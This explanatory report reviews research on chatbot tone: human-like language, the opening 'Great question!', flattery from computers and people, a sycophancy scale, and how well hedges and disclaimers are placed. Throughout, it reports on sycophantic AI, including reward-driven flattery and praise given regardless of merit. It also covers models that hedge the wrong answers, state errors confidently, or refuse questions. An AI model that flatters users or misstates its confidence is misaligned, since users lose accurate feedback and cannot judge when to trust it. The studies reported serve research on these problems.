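In LMSys and PRISM, the two replies usually came from different models, so they differed in much more than tone, and people might reject one for other reasons. For example, one user asked how old the chatbot was, and the rejected model said "i am 30 years old", which sounds human but is false. Another user asked how to animate part of a web page, and the rejected model asked for more context while GPT-4 explained how to do it. A third asked for information about legalising marijuana, and the rejected reply was a rambling reminiscence about Colorado.

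Refusals could add to the problem. A chatbot that declines a request usually says "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and "I" is associated with a high HumT score. If people prefer answers over refusals, they would appear to prefer less human language.

Padding is even harder to separate from tone. "No problem, I can help you with that!" is human-like and useless, and it uses up part of the 300 characters that HumT measures. A reader who wanted only the answer would reject it, and so would one who disliked a machine sounding eager. To separate the two, a study would have to compare replies that are equally long and informative but differ in tone, such as "I'd boil it for ten minutes" and "Boil the egg for ten minutes".

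People wrote the Reddit comments, so the readers who preferred the less personal ones were not objecting to a machine imitating a human. People who want information may prefer impersonal answers, whether a person or a machine writes them. This would explain much of the HumT result without the uncanny valley or any special dislike of human-like machines.

The result also comes from English text and from older models, such as early versions of Llama and Claude. Users voting on newer models seem to prefer a livelier tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a 2025 analysis of votes from the website that supplied the LMSys data, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of replies from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to insult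 them.

If cheerfulness itself produced that 64%, it would add almost 0.6 points under the Bradley-Terry model, more than the 0.4 points that made praise a habit in the earlier example. But the analysis can't rule out that better models are also more cheerful. Cheerful language is also not quite the same as human-like language, and warmth and HumT had a correlation of only 0.45. For example, a guidebook's "Lisbon is a wonderful city with superb food" could be very positive without sounding like a particular person.

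### People who want a more human chatbot

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI that was more human-like than the one they had just used.

This only seems to contradict the HumT result, because the participants meant something different by "human-like". When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% how quickly it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. HumT doesn't measure any of the three most common factors, because it uses only the opening words of a single reply. Someone could therefore want a chatbot to follow a conversation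 as well as a person does and still prefer replies that don't open with "Great question!"

People may also like some human warmth but not too much. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a Llama model. The versions ranged from cold and formal (−1 on the researchers' scale) to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried hard to make friends (+1). Participants liked the moderately friendly version (0.5) better than either extreme, but they did not find the friendly versions any more helpful.

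Kirk and colleagues compare the drop in liking at the friendly end of the scale to the uncanny valley. But liking did not recover after the drop, as it does in the uncanny valley, and people who try too hard to make friends are off-putting too. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 other models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, close to the most popular version. If that is right, today's typical assistant is not in an uncanny valley for the average user, and making it much colder would make it less popular.

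### The task changes the preferred tone

Most of those averages combine very different requests. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues asked 327 employees of a large American technology company to choose a chatbot's style for seven tasks. Participants moved sliders from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) for formality, personification, empathy, sociability and humour, and watched the chatbot's replies change. Personification meant using "I", conversational fillers and, at the top of the scale, stories about the chatbot's supposed experiences.

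Participants set personification and empathy lowest for coding, at an average of 2.14 each. The table shows how much higher or lower they set three of the sliders for the other tasks, adjusted for age, gender and job.

| Task | Personification | Empathy | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | +0.36 | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Customer service | +0.46 | +0.83 | −0.05 |
| Scheduling | +0.59 | +0.57 | +0.29 |
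| Playing a computer game | +0.67 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Wellbeing at work | +0.76 | +1.27 | +0.32 |
| Writing stories | +0.92 | +0.72 | +0.86 |

A single default tone can't suit all of these. A sympathetic opening that helps someone under stress is a nuisance to a programmer with a syntax error. People may also want one human quality without another. In customer service, participants wanted quite a lot of empathy but almost no jokes.

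Even so, only one personification setting averaged slightly above 3, the middle of the scale, and the overall average was 2.68. This suggests that participants wanted some human traits, although people who are unsure what they want often leave a slider near the middle. The chatbots also didn't solve real problems, so participants had to imagine how a tone would feel during work.

The comments resemble those about DumT. One participant complained that sociable replies buried useful information in "unnecessarily wordy answers", and another that too much empathy made replies "obnoxiously long-winded". Only 12 of the 327 objected in principle to a chatbot showing empathy. Nobody asked the others directly, so more may have agreed, but in this group objections to length seem to have been more common than objections to false feeling.

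*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on tone, in which 26 people planned a trip to Turkey, chose a smartphone and checked claims about a detox diet. Each person used an energetic and sociable version of GPT-4.1 for one task, a methodical version for another and a neutral version for the third. The energetic version wrote the longest replies. No version was best overall, and the version participants trusted most and were most willing to delegate work to varied by task. Most participants wanted to choose the assistant's style themselves or have it adapt.

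The study had only eight or nine conversations for each combination of its three tasks and three assistants, too few to show which style suits which task. The participants were also mostly young men with a background in computing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that employees in technical jobs wanted less personification than those in business jobs (averages of 2.44 and 2.83), so other users might accept the energetic assistant more readily.

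### Different people, different tastes

Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or experience with chatbots among the PRISM participants, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no differences by age or gender. These results make it less likely that the dislike of human-like language is confined to one generation or one sex. But the average preference in PRISM was only about 4%, so a difference between groups would be hard to detect.

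The effects of human-like design differed between countries in a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who gave each of 2,400 people in six countries one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots had a human name, used emoji and informal language, and varied their response times. One of these and one of the other two were warm and sociable. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the chatbot that was informal but not warm had the opposite effect.

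The researchers had thought Japanese participants might be more open to human-like machines, since some Japanese traditions attribute a spirit to objects. They suggest an uncanny valley as one explanation for the negative reaction, but they did not measure eeriness, and even the most human-like version did not reliably seem more human to Japanese participants. Informal language from a stranger may simply have seemed rude, particularly without warmth. Each chatbot had about 100 participants in each country, and the researchers treat these differences as exploratory.

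People who turn to AI for emotional support also differ, though the evidence here concerns what makes them trust it. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 such users in seven countries and estimated how strongly trust rises with perceived human likeness when other qualities, such as privacy, stay the same. The coefficient was 0.30 in Britain and the United States, 0.14 in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and 0.04 in Italy and Spain, where it was indistinguishable from zero. It was also close to zero for people aged 45 and over.

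Human likeness was more closely tied to the benefits women saw in emotional support from AI than to those men saw. This is compatible with the PRISM data, which showed no gender difference, because two groups can want the same tone on average but attach different importance to it. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed each person only once and analysed only people who already used AI for emotional support. People who find a machine's sympathy repellent would mostly have avoided such use, and those who already trusted their chatbot may have come to see it as more human because they trusted it.

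Personality could matter too. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 32 students into four personality types and had each do four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students didn't know which model they were using. On average, they rated the two models almost equally helpful, at 3.87 and 3.85 out of 5. But the analytical "Rationals" rated GPT-4 higher (4.3 to 3.7), while the imaginative "Idealists" rated Claude higher (4.4 to 3.6).

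Only four students of each type used each model, so one or two unusual people could have produced these gaps. The models also differ in ways other than tone, and several of the students' comments were about accuracy. The study is more useful as an example of how an average can hide opposite tastes than as evidence about personality.

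## Why does praise before the answer put some people off?

An opening such as "Great question!" may annoy regular users of a chatbot because they have plenty of chances to notice that everyone gets the same compliment. People usually like those who praise them, even when they can tell that the praise is insincere, and they also like computers that praise them. But flattery works best on the person it is meant for, and it works less well once that person suspects a motive or notices that everyone gets the same praise.

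### Praise from a computer

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. One group received supposedly sincere praise. A second received flattery that they knew did not depend on how well they did. The third received only generic comments.

Compared with the third group, the flattered participants felt better, rated the interaction more highly and thought better of the computer. They also thought they had performed better, though the flattery gave them no reason to. Participants who received sincere praise reacted much the same way. With only about 14 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. Still, it suggests that people can enjoy a compliment they know to be baseless.

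*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a modern chatbot that took people's side in personal conflicts. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been right.

### Computers as social actors

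One explanation, known as "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers are not people. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) based their case for this view on 35 studies. They usually took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and repeated the experiment. For flattery, they started with the finding that people like praise from others "even if the praise is undeserved".

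Their experiment on politeness shows that even a computer displaying only text and buttons can produce a social reaction. Twenty-two people learned 20 facts about Americans from the computer, which then tested them and told them it had done a great job as a tutor. Half of the participants evaluated it on the same machine, and the other half on a different machine across the room. Those who used the same machine rated it better on 20 of 22 adjectives, as if they were being polite to it.

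Afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. They all used computers daily, and none reported thinking about the programmer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the reaction is automatic and does not require believing that the machine is human. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, also argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly".

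If people are also polite to chatbots, the ratings that a chatbot's own app collects may understate the dislike. Reeves and Nass similarly advised companies not to let a computer demonstrate a product and then ask for opinions of it. But these experiments were small and took place when computers that praised people were a novelty.

The same view can explain why praise annoys people, because a social actor can also be rude. Reeves and Nass borrow four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker should say what is true, say as much as the conversation needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. They argue that listeners assume a speaker who breaks a rule is inattentive, sarcastic or deliberately unpleasant. A cook who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg and gets "Great question!" might suspect any of these. But Reeves and Nass also believe that most people would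 choose politeness over brevity, even at work. To predict whether a chatbot's compliment will please or annoy, we need to know how people react to flattery from each other.

### Why people accept flattery

Psychologists call attempts to win someone's liking, such as flattery, ingratiation. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation made people like the ingratiator more, but only slightly improved their opinion of the ingratiator's performance. The effects also depended on how transparent the tactic was and on whether the person judging it was the target or an onlooker. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, praise would make them like an assistant more without making its answers seem much better.

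*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews several reasons why the target of flattery usually accepts it. Flattery is pleasant to hear and raises self-esteem. People also feel they should return a kindness, and find it hard to dislike someone who thinks well of them. Most people already have a good opinion of themselves, so a compliment sounds correct and they see no need to question the speaker's motive.

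Flattery can work even on people who recognise it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), gave students a leaflet from a fictional department store that praised their sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery meant to sell clothes. But their immediate attitudes to the store were more positive than their considered ones, and better predicted whether they expected to shop there. According to HKUST, one of these studies involved 55 students, and the researchers asked them about the store again three days later.

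In another test, Chan and Sengupta asked some participants to write about a part of their personality they wanted to change, and others about a trait they valued. The flattery more strongly affected the unreflective attitudes of those who had just criticised themselves. This supports TechRadar's suggestion that a chatbot's praise matters most to people who lack confidence.

A user could therefore roll their eyes at "Great question!" and still like the assistant slightly more for it, but their complaints would reveal only the considered attitude. The students read just one leaflet, though, and a regular user may receive the same compliment many times a week. The leaflet study can't show whether the pleasure lasts with that much repetition.

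### Why onlookers are harder to charm

An onlooker gets none of the pleasure of a compliment and has more reason to wonder what the flatterer wants. Rogers and colleagues point to expressions such as "sucking up to the boss", which describe flattery as onlookers see it. In their studies, which had 4,612 participants, people often thought a leader who did favours for flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. Participants also considered such leaders less competent.

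This may affect what users say about chatbots in public. Someone who proudly posts a chatbot's praise risks looking naive, while someone who mocks it looks shrewd. If so, social media would make the dislike seem more common than it is. Readers of these posts are also onlookers, because the chatbot was praising somebody else.

Onlookers can object to a compliment even when it appears sincere. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) found across four experiments that people who see someone else receive such a compliment feel envy, even if their considered opinion of the speaker is favourable. Envy seems a less likely reaction to a chatbot, since anyone can get the same praise by asking it a question.

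However, onlookers do not always react badly to praise. In Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae*, 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate in a student election. In some versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of the department he was visiting. Students from that department liked him better than students did when the speech had no compliment. When he complimented a different department, his rating was between the other two and did not differ reliably from either.

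In a larger second experiment, the candidate was running for political office and spoke either to university students or to farmers. The compliment improved his rating among both the people he flattered and the onlookers, and suspicion of his motives did not explain the results. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that onlookers may have taken the compliment as a sign that the candidate was kind. A reader might see one friendly remark from a chatbot the same way, but probably not after seeing a dozen screenshots of it effusively praising trivial requests.

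### When people suspect a motive

Customers learn how salespeople operate and use that knowledge to defend themselves. Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for a person's beliefs about the motives and tactics of people who try to persuade them. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* trace the persuasion knowledge model to a 1994 paper by Friestad and Wright.

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people use what they know about persuasion to judge a salesperson. Customers and onlookers both took an ulterior motive into account when it was obvious. When it was less obvious, preoccupied customers considered the salesperson more sincere than onlookers did, because onlookers had attention to spare and were more likely to think of a motive.

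Cavazza and Guidetti cite studies in which customers were more likely to trust a salesperson who complimented them. In other studies they cite, this benefit shrank or reversed once customers suspected an ulterior motive.

A chatbot's developer gains when users come back or pay for a subscription. Users who followed the news about ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 have heard of this motive, so they may think of it when they next read "Great question!" and the praise could sound manipulative. Other users may see the same words as harmless politeness.

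Campbell and Kirmani's results also suggest that a user absorbed in a difficult task is less likely to question the assistant's sincerity. But that user also has the most reason to resent a preamble, because it delays the answer. Complaints from people in a hurry may therefore have more to do with reading time than with suspicion. Someone who asks for an opinion of a business plan has more time to consider the assistant's motives and more to lose from a false compliment.

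### Praise that everyone gets

A compliment is informative only if the speaker gives it more often to good work than to poor work. Suppose a user thinks that a question is equally likely to be good or poor. An effusive speaker praises 95% of good questions and 90% of poor ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after we have seen its effect, the probability that a praised question is good is

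$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{praise})=\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.90}\approx0.51$$

The praise raises the user's belief that the question is good from 50% to about 51%. A selective speaker who praises 40% of good questions and 5% of poor ones would raise it to about 89%. The rates in the table are invented, but they show how much selectivity can matter.

| | Effusive speaker | Selective speaker |
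|---|---|---|
| Good questions that receive praise | 95% | 40% |
| Poor questions that receive praise | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that the question is good, after praise | 51% | 89% |
| Chance that the question is good, after no praise | 33% | 39% |
| Average information from the speaker's reaction | 0.007 bits | 0.14 bits |

On average, the user learns about 20 times as much about the question from the selective speaker as from the effusive one. When the effusive speaker gives no praise, the user's belief that the question is good falls from 50% to 33%, a larger change than praise would produce. A user who is used to constant praise may therefore take a plain answer as a snub.

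The information in a compliment depends on the ratio between the two rates of praise. This ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, for the effusive speaker and 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, for the selective speaker. An assistant that praised 5% of questions at random would have a ratio of 1, so its compliments would be rare but carry no information about the quality of the question. The model in the earlier example of preference training also has a ratio of 1, because it learned to praise 86% of the time whatever the question. Developers who want praise to be informative would have to make it depend on the quality of the question, because praising less often would not be enough.

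A new user does not know these rates. A user who assumes that an effusive assistant praises selectively will be 89% sure that their question was good, when only 51% is justified. They may discover the mistake when a silly question gets the same compliment, or by comparing replies with a friend. This could be more unpleasant than receiving no praise, because it casts doubt on the earlier compliments too.

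Some users describe this loss of information. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what users write about ChatGPT's sycophancy, includes the comment "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Other users lost motivation and began to doubt their work after realising that their confidence was based on flattery. The complaint appears to be uncommon, since only about 1.29% of the discussions mentioned a problem with trust. Some users welcomed the validation.

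A speaker who praises everything also has trouble expressing strong approval. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, found sycophantic replies in six participants' chats. Some open with phrases like "Absolutely correct!" and "You've hit the nail on the head", and one with "YES. YES. A THOUSAND TIMES YES." If "You're absolutely right" is routine, a chatbot can signal real enthusiasm only with capitals, repetition or more extreme wording.

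The calculation shows what a user can learn from praise, but not how the user will feel about it. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, the flattery also had a ratio of 1, yet people enjoyed it and thought better of their work. The loss of information matters most to users who want the assistant's judgement. A programmer who only wants working code can ignore "Great question!" But when a student asks whether an essay is any good, the answer itself may be praise, and if the assistant praises everything, the student can't tell from that whether the essay is good.

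### The Social Sycophancy Scale

The experiments on flattery between people don't show which part of a chatbot's manner puts people off. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that separates three parts of that manner. It was tested on 877 people in three samples of 291, 291 and 295. Each participant read a conversation between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot.

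In the first sample, the researchers tried 30 statements on nine themes, including hedging and inauthenticity. They dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness because the answers did not fit consistently with the rest, so the final scale does not ask directly whether the chatbot seemed sincere. For the second and third samples, they used conversations in which the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The final scale has eight statements, in which A is the user:

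- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported A's viewpoint, did not disagree with A's points and did not question A's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it showed excessive flattery, appeared eager to please A and prioritised getting into A's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and appeared excited to engage with A.

The table shows how strongly each part correlated with participants' other opinions of the chatbot. Each cell gives the correlation for the second sample, followed by the one for the third.

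| | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, while people who found it excited tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. Because the opposite effects partly cancel out in an overall sycophancy score, that score correlated only weakly with trust (−0.08 in one sample and −0.11 in the other).

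Obsequiousness and excitement also overlap, with a correlation of 0.32 in both samples, so each partly masks the other's relation to trust. A partial correlation corrects for this by estimating how two ratings vary together when a third stays the same. If *O* is obsequiousness, *T* trust and *E* excitement, it is

$$r_{OT\cdot E}=\frac{r_{OT}-r_{OE}\,r_{TE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{OE}^2)(1-r_{TE}^2)}}$$

Based on the published figures, the correlation between obsequiousness and trust strengthens to about −0.37 in the second sample and −0.46 in the third, while the correlation between excitement and trust rises to about 0.35 and 0.40. Agreement, otherwise unrelated to trust, has a correlation with it of about 0.2 in both samples when obsequiousness is held constant. Readers may have trusted a chatbot slightly more when it agreed with the user, provided it was not obsequious.

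An assistant may be able to drop its flattery and remain enthusiastic. In the second sample, chatbots told to flatter the user scored 3.82 out of 5 for obsequiousness, and those told to challenge the user scored 2.17. Their excitement scores were much closer, at 3.93 and 3.51, so even a chatbot that argued with the user could seem keen to talk. "Have you tried steaming them?" might show more interest in the cook's eggs than "Great question!" does.

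These findings do not prove that obsequiousness causes distrust, because a participant who already distrusted the chatbot may have interpreted ordinary courtesy as grovelling. The wording of the scale also favours a negative result, because someone who enjoyed the flattery would be less likely to call it "excessive". The statements about excitement contain no such criticism, so the difference in wording may explain part of the contrast.

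### Does this hold for the person being praised?

Everyone who filled in the Social Sycophancy Scale was an onlooker rather than the user in the conversation. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that people notice sycophancy less when it is directed at them. Someone who believes their argument is sound has no reason to be suspicious when a chatbot agrees with it. Research on flattery between people also suggests this, so the link between obsequiousness and distrust is probably weaker for users than for onlookers.

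Studies in which people talked to the chatbot themselves support this, although they combined praise with agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no reliable difference in trust or satisfaction between a model's ordinary voice and more sycophantic versions, so the extra flattery seems to have had little effect on either. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports on experiments in which participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

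Whether a rater is the target of flattery or an onlooker also matters for training. Paid raters who compare replies to other people's questions are onlookers, and in the earlier test by Bharadwaj and colleagues they split about evenly on sycophantic replies. Users who give a thumbs-up to a reply in their own chat are targets, so their ratings should reward flattery more, which fits OpenAI's experience in April 2025.

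People who receive a compliment can come to see it as an onlooker would. The first "Great question!" may feel personal, but a user who has seen the same words in a friend's chat knows that the praise wasn't about the question. This would explain why flattery can work in a short experiment and still irritate regular users, but researchers haven't tested this directly. They could have one person chat with an assistant over several weeks while others read the same conversations, and ask all of them to fill in the scale. The assistant would have to give the same answers with and without the opening praise, so that agreement with the user could not affect the result.

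## When do hedges and disclaimers help, and when do they annoy?

Hedges help when a chatbot puts them on the answers most likely to be wrong and the reader can check those answers. If every answer has one, they are padding, and readers may suspect the chatbot of dodging blame. Fairly good evidence shows that hedges change how much people rely on an answer. It is less clear whether hedges irritate people, because few researchers have measured it.

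### Four kinds of caution

Users who complain about hedging may mean any of four habits. The table shows each one in an invented reply to someone who asks whether they can eat eggs two weeks past their date.

| Habit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting uncertainty | "They're probably fine if you kept them in the fridge, but not if they sat on the counter." | To show how far the reader can rely on the answer |
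| Stock disclaimer | "I'm not a food-safety expert, so please consult a professional." | To warn about the speaker, whatever the question |
| Refusing to take a side | "Some people would eat them and others would not." | To avoid making a judgement |
| Softening for politeness | "You might want to crack them into a separate bowl first." | To make advice sound less like an order |

The word "might" is merely polite in the advice about the bowl, but it expresses doubt in "the eggs might be off". Training a model to avoid the word would remove a useful warning along with the politeness.

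Hedges can help in an argument. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts phrases such as "I think" and "it depends" in a model's favour, on the grounds that people feel less urge to argue with someone who admits there may be more to consider. It gives no credit for "empty filler with no real limit on certainty".

Refusing to take a side is reasonable when people disagree about values, and the reply can still be informative. Cheng and colleagues' retrained model, for example, described the main positions on abortion. But whether an egg is safe to eat is a question of fact, so a reply that only reports what other people would do doesn't help the cook.

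### Why constant hedging sounds evasive

*Conversational Concurrency* (2024) points out that Paul Grice's rules of conversation, known as maxims, can conflict, because a speaker may need to say something without having enough evidence for it. A hedge can resolve this conflict. For example, "probably ten minutes" gives a cook a number and shows that it may be wrong.

An unnecessary hedge breaks one or more of the same maxims:

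- **Quantity:** A hedge that appears on every answer adds words but no information.
- **Relevance:** Advice to consult a professional is beside the point for someone boiling an egg.
- **Manner:** "It could perhaps be argued that ten minutes may be sufficient" is neither clear nor brief.

When a remark doesn't help the listener, an obvious guess is that it helps the speaker. This may be why a routine "please consult a professional" sounds like a company protecting itself.

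Some users think chatbots hedge to avoid blame. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 186 people why an AI search engine had expressed uncertainty about medical questions. One answered that it was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong", and a few others gave similarly unflattering reasons. But 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. The search engine hedged only half of its answers. Users might have been more suspicious if it had hedged them all, but the experiment did not test this.

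### One hundred answers, ten of them wrong

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If it hedges all of them, a hedged answer is 90% likely to be right, which is what the reader would have assumed anyway. If it instead hedges only 20, and 8 of those are wrong, the hedged answers are 60% accurate (12 out of 20) and the others are 97.5% accurate (78 out of 80).

| | All 100 hedged | 20 hedged at random | 20 hedged, 8 of them wrong |
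|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the other answers | | 90% | 97.5% |
| Average number of errors found by checking 20 answers, hedged ones first | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The middle column shows that hedging less often is not enough, just as praising less often was not. A reader who has time to check 20 answers benefits only if the hedges are on the doubtful ones.

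Some users would find even the good hedges in the last column overcautious, since 12 of the 20 hedged answers are right. The two wrong answers without a hedge are also more dangerous than before, because the reader now has good reason to trust answers without one.

### How well do chatbots place their hedges?

Chatbots place hedges badly. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a vital detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was some indication that an answer might be wrong. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

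By these figures, about 17 of every 100 answers were hedged, and 11 of those were wrong. Of the 83 unhedged answers, 33 were also wrong, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have found a quarter of the errors. The models also often answered questions that made no sense as if nothing were wrong. They asked for the missing detail about a third of the time, but when they answered instead, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned that something was missing or stated the model's assumption.

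Sadi and colleagues told the models to be accurate and concise, which may have discouraged hedging. They also made the questions unusually hard, and stronger models would make fewer errors. Still, many of the answers needed a hedge and didn't have one, which goes against the idea that chatbots simply hedge too much. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, also complain that language models often state their output very confidently.

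A model's hedges can indicate how likely its answer is to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted a Qwen model's answers by how certain their wording was. Answers with wording such as "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for "likely" and 28.3% for "possibly". Accuracy fell in the same order for a Llama model. However, 67% of Qwen's answers contained no such wording, and those were right only 58.7% of the time.

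One way to score hedging is to measure how often a random right answer sounds more confident than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect hedging gives 1. The 20 well-placed hedges in the invented example score 0.83, while Sadi and colleagues' models scored 0.56. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence signals, such as the probabilities they assign to their own answers, typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. A developer could therefore make a model's wording much more informative by matching it to those signals, though some errors would still sound confident.

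### What hedges do to readers

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

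| | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Correct when the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% | |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Neither kind removed the harm from the AI's wrong answers, since people without the AI did best on the questions it got wrong.

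Kim and colleagues added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges should not have helped people tell which answers to doubt. They probably helped because this AI's answers warranted doubt in general. People searched the internet themselves 34.1% of the time when they saw a first-person hedge, compared with 23.0% when they didn't see one.

The same hedges could do harm on a better system. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, hedging would have cost them about nine percentage points overall:

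$$0.9\times(83.1-94.8)+0.1\times(48.0-32.8)\approx-9.0$$

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that match the model's own confidence. In the experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. On the 0.5-to-1 scale above, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The explanations left out information about reliability that was present in the models' internal confidence.

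The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in answers when the wording was more certain. When the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling them apart, so padding can mislead readers as well as waste their time.

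Better hedges did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most participants lacked the specialised knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up. Even an accurate "I'm not sure" is of little use to someone who has no other source to check.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much a hedge's effect depends on its placement. In a joint task, people accepted 59% of the AI's wrong turns when none were hedged, but only 34% when the researchers hedged every wrong turn and no others. Acceptance of the correct turns barely changed. When the researchers instead placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance of those turns dropped from 87% to 49%, while the drop for the hedged wrong turns was too small to rule out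 chance.

The wording used to express certainty or doubt also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A developer who wants people to check an answer without discarding it would have to avoid "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

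Weak hedges may go unnoticed. Participants in *But it sounded confident* rated a chatbot's medical advice as confident even when the researchers had worded it tentatively, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." The word "just" may have cancelled the effect of "probably".

### Do hedges irritate people?

Most of these experiments measured trust or confidence, not irritation. The clearest recent evidence on satisfaction comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people each saw 18 questions with answers. Some answers were right and some wrong, and for most participants either two or four were refusals. People were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones, and least satisfied with "I'm unable to answer that question", even though they could partly tell that the wrong answers were less accurate.

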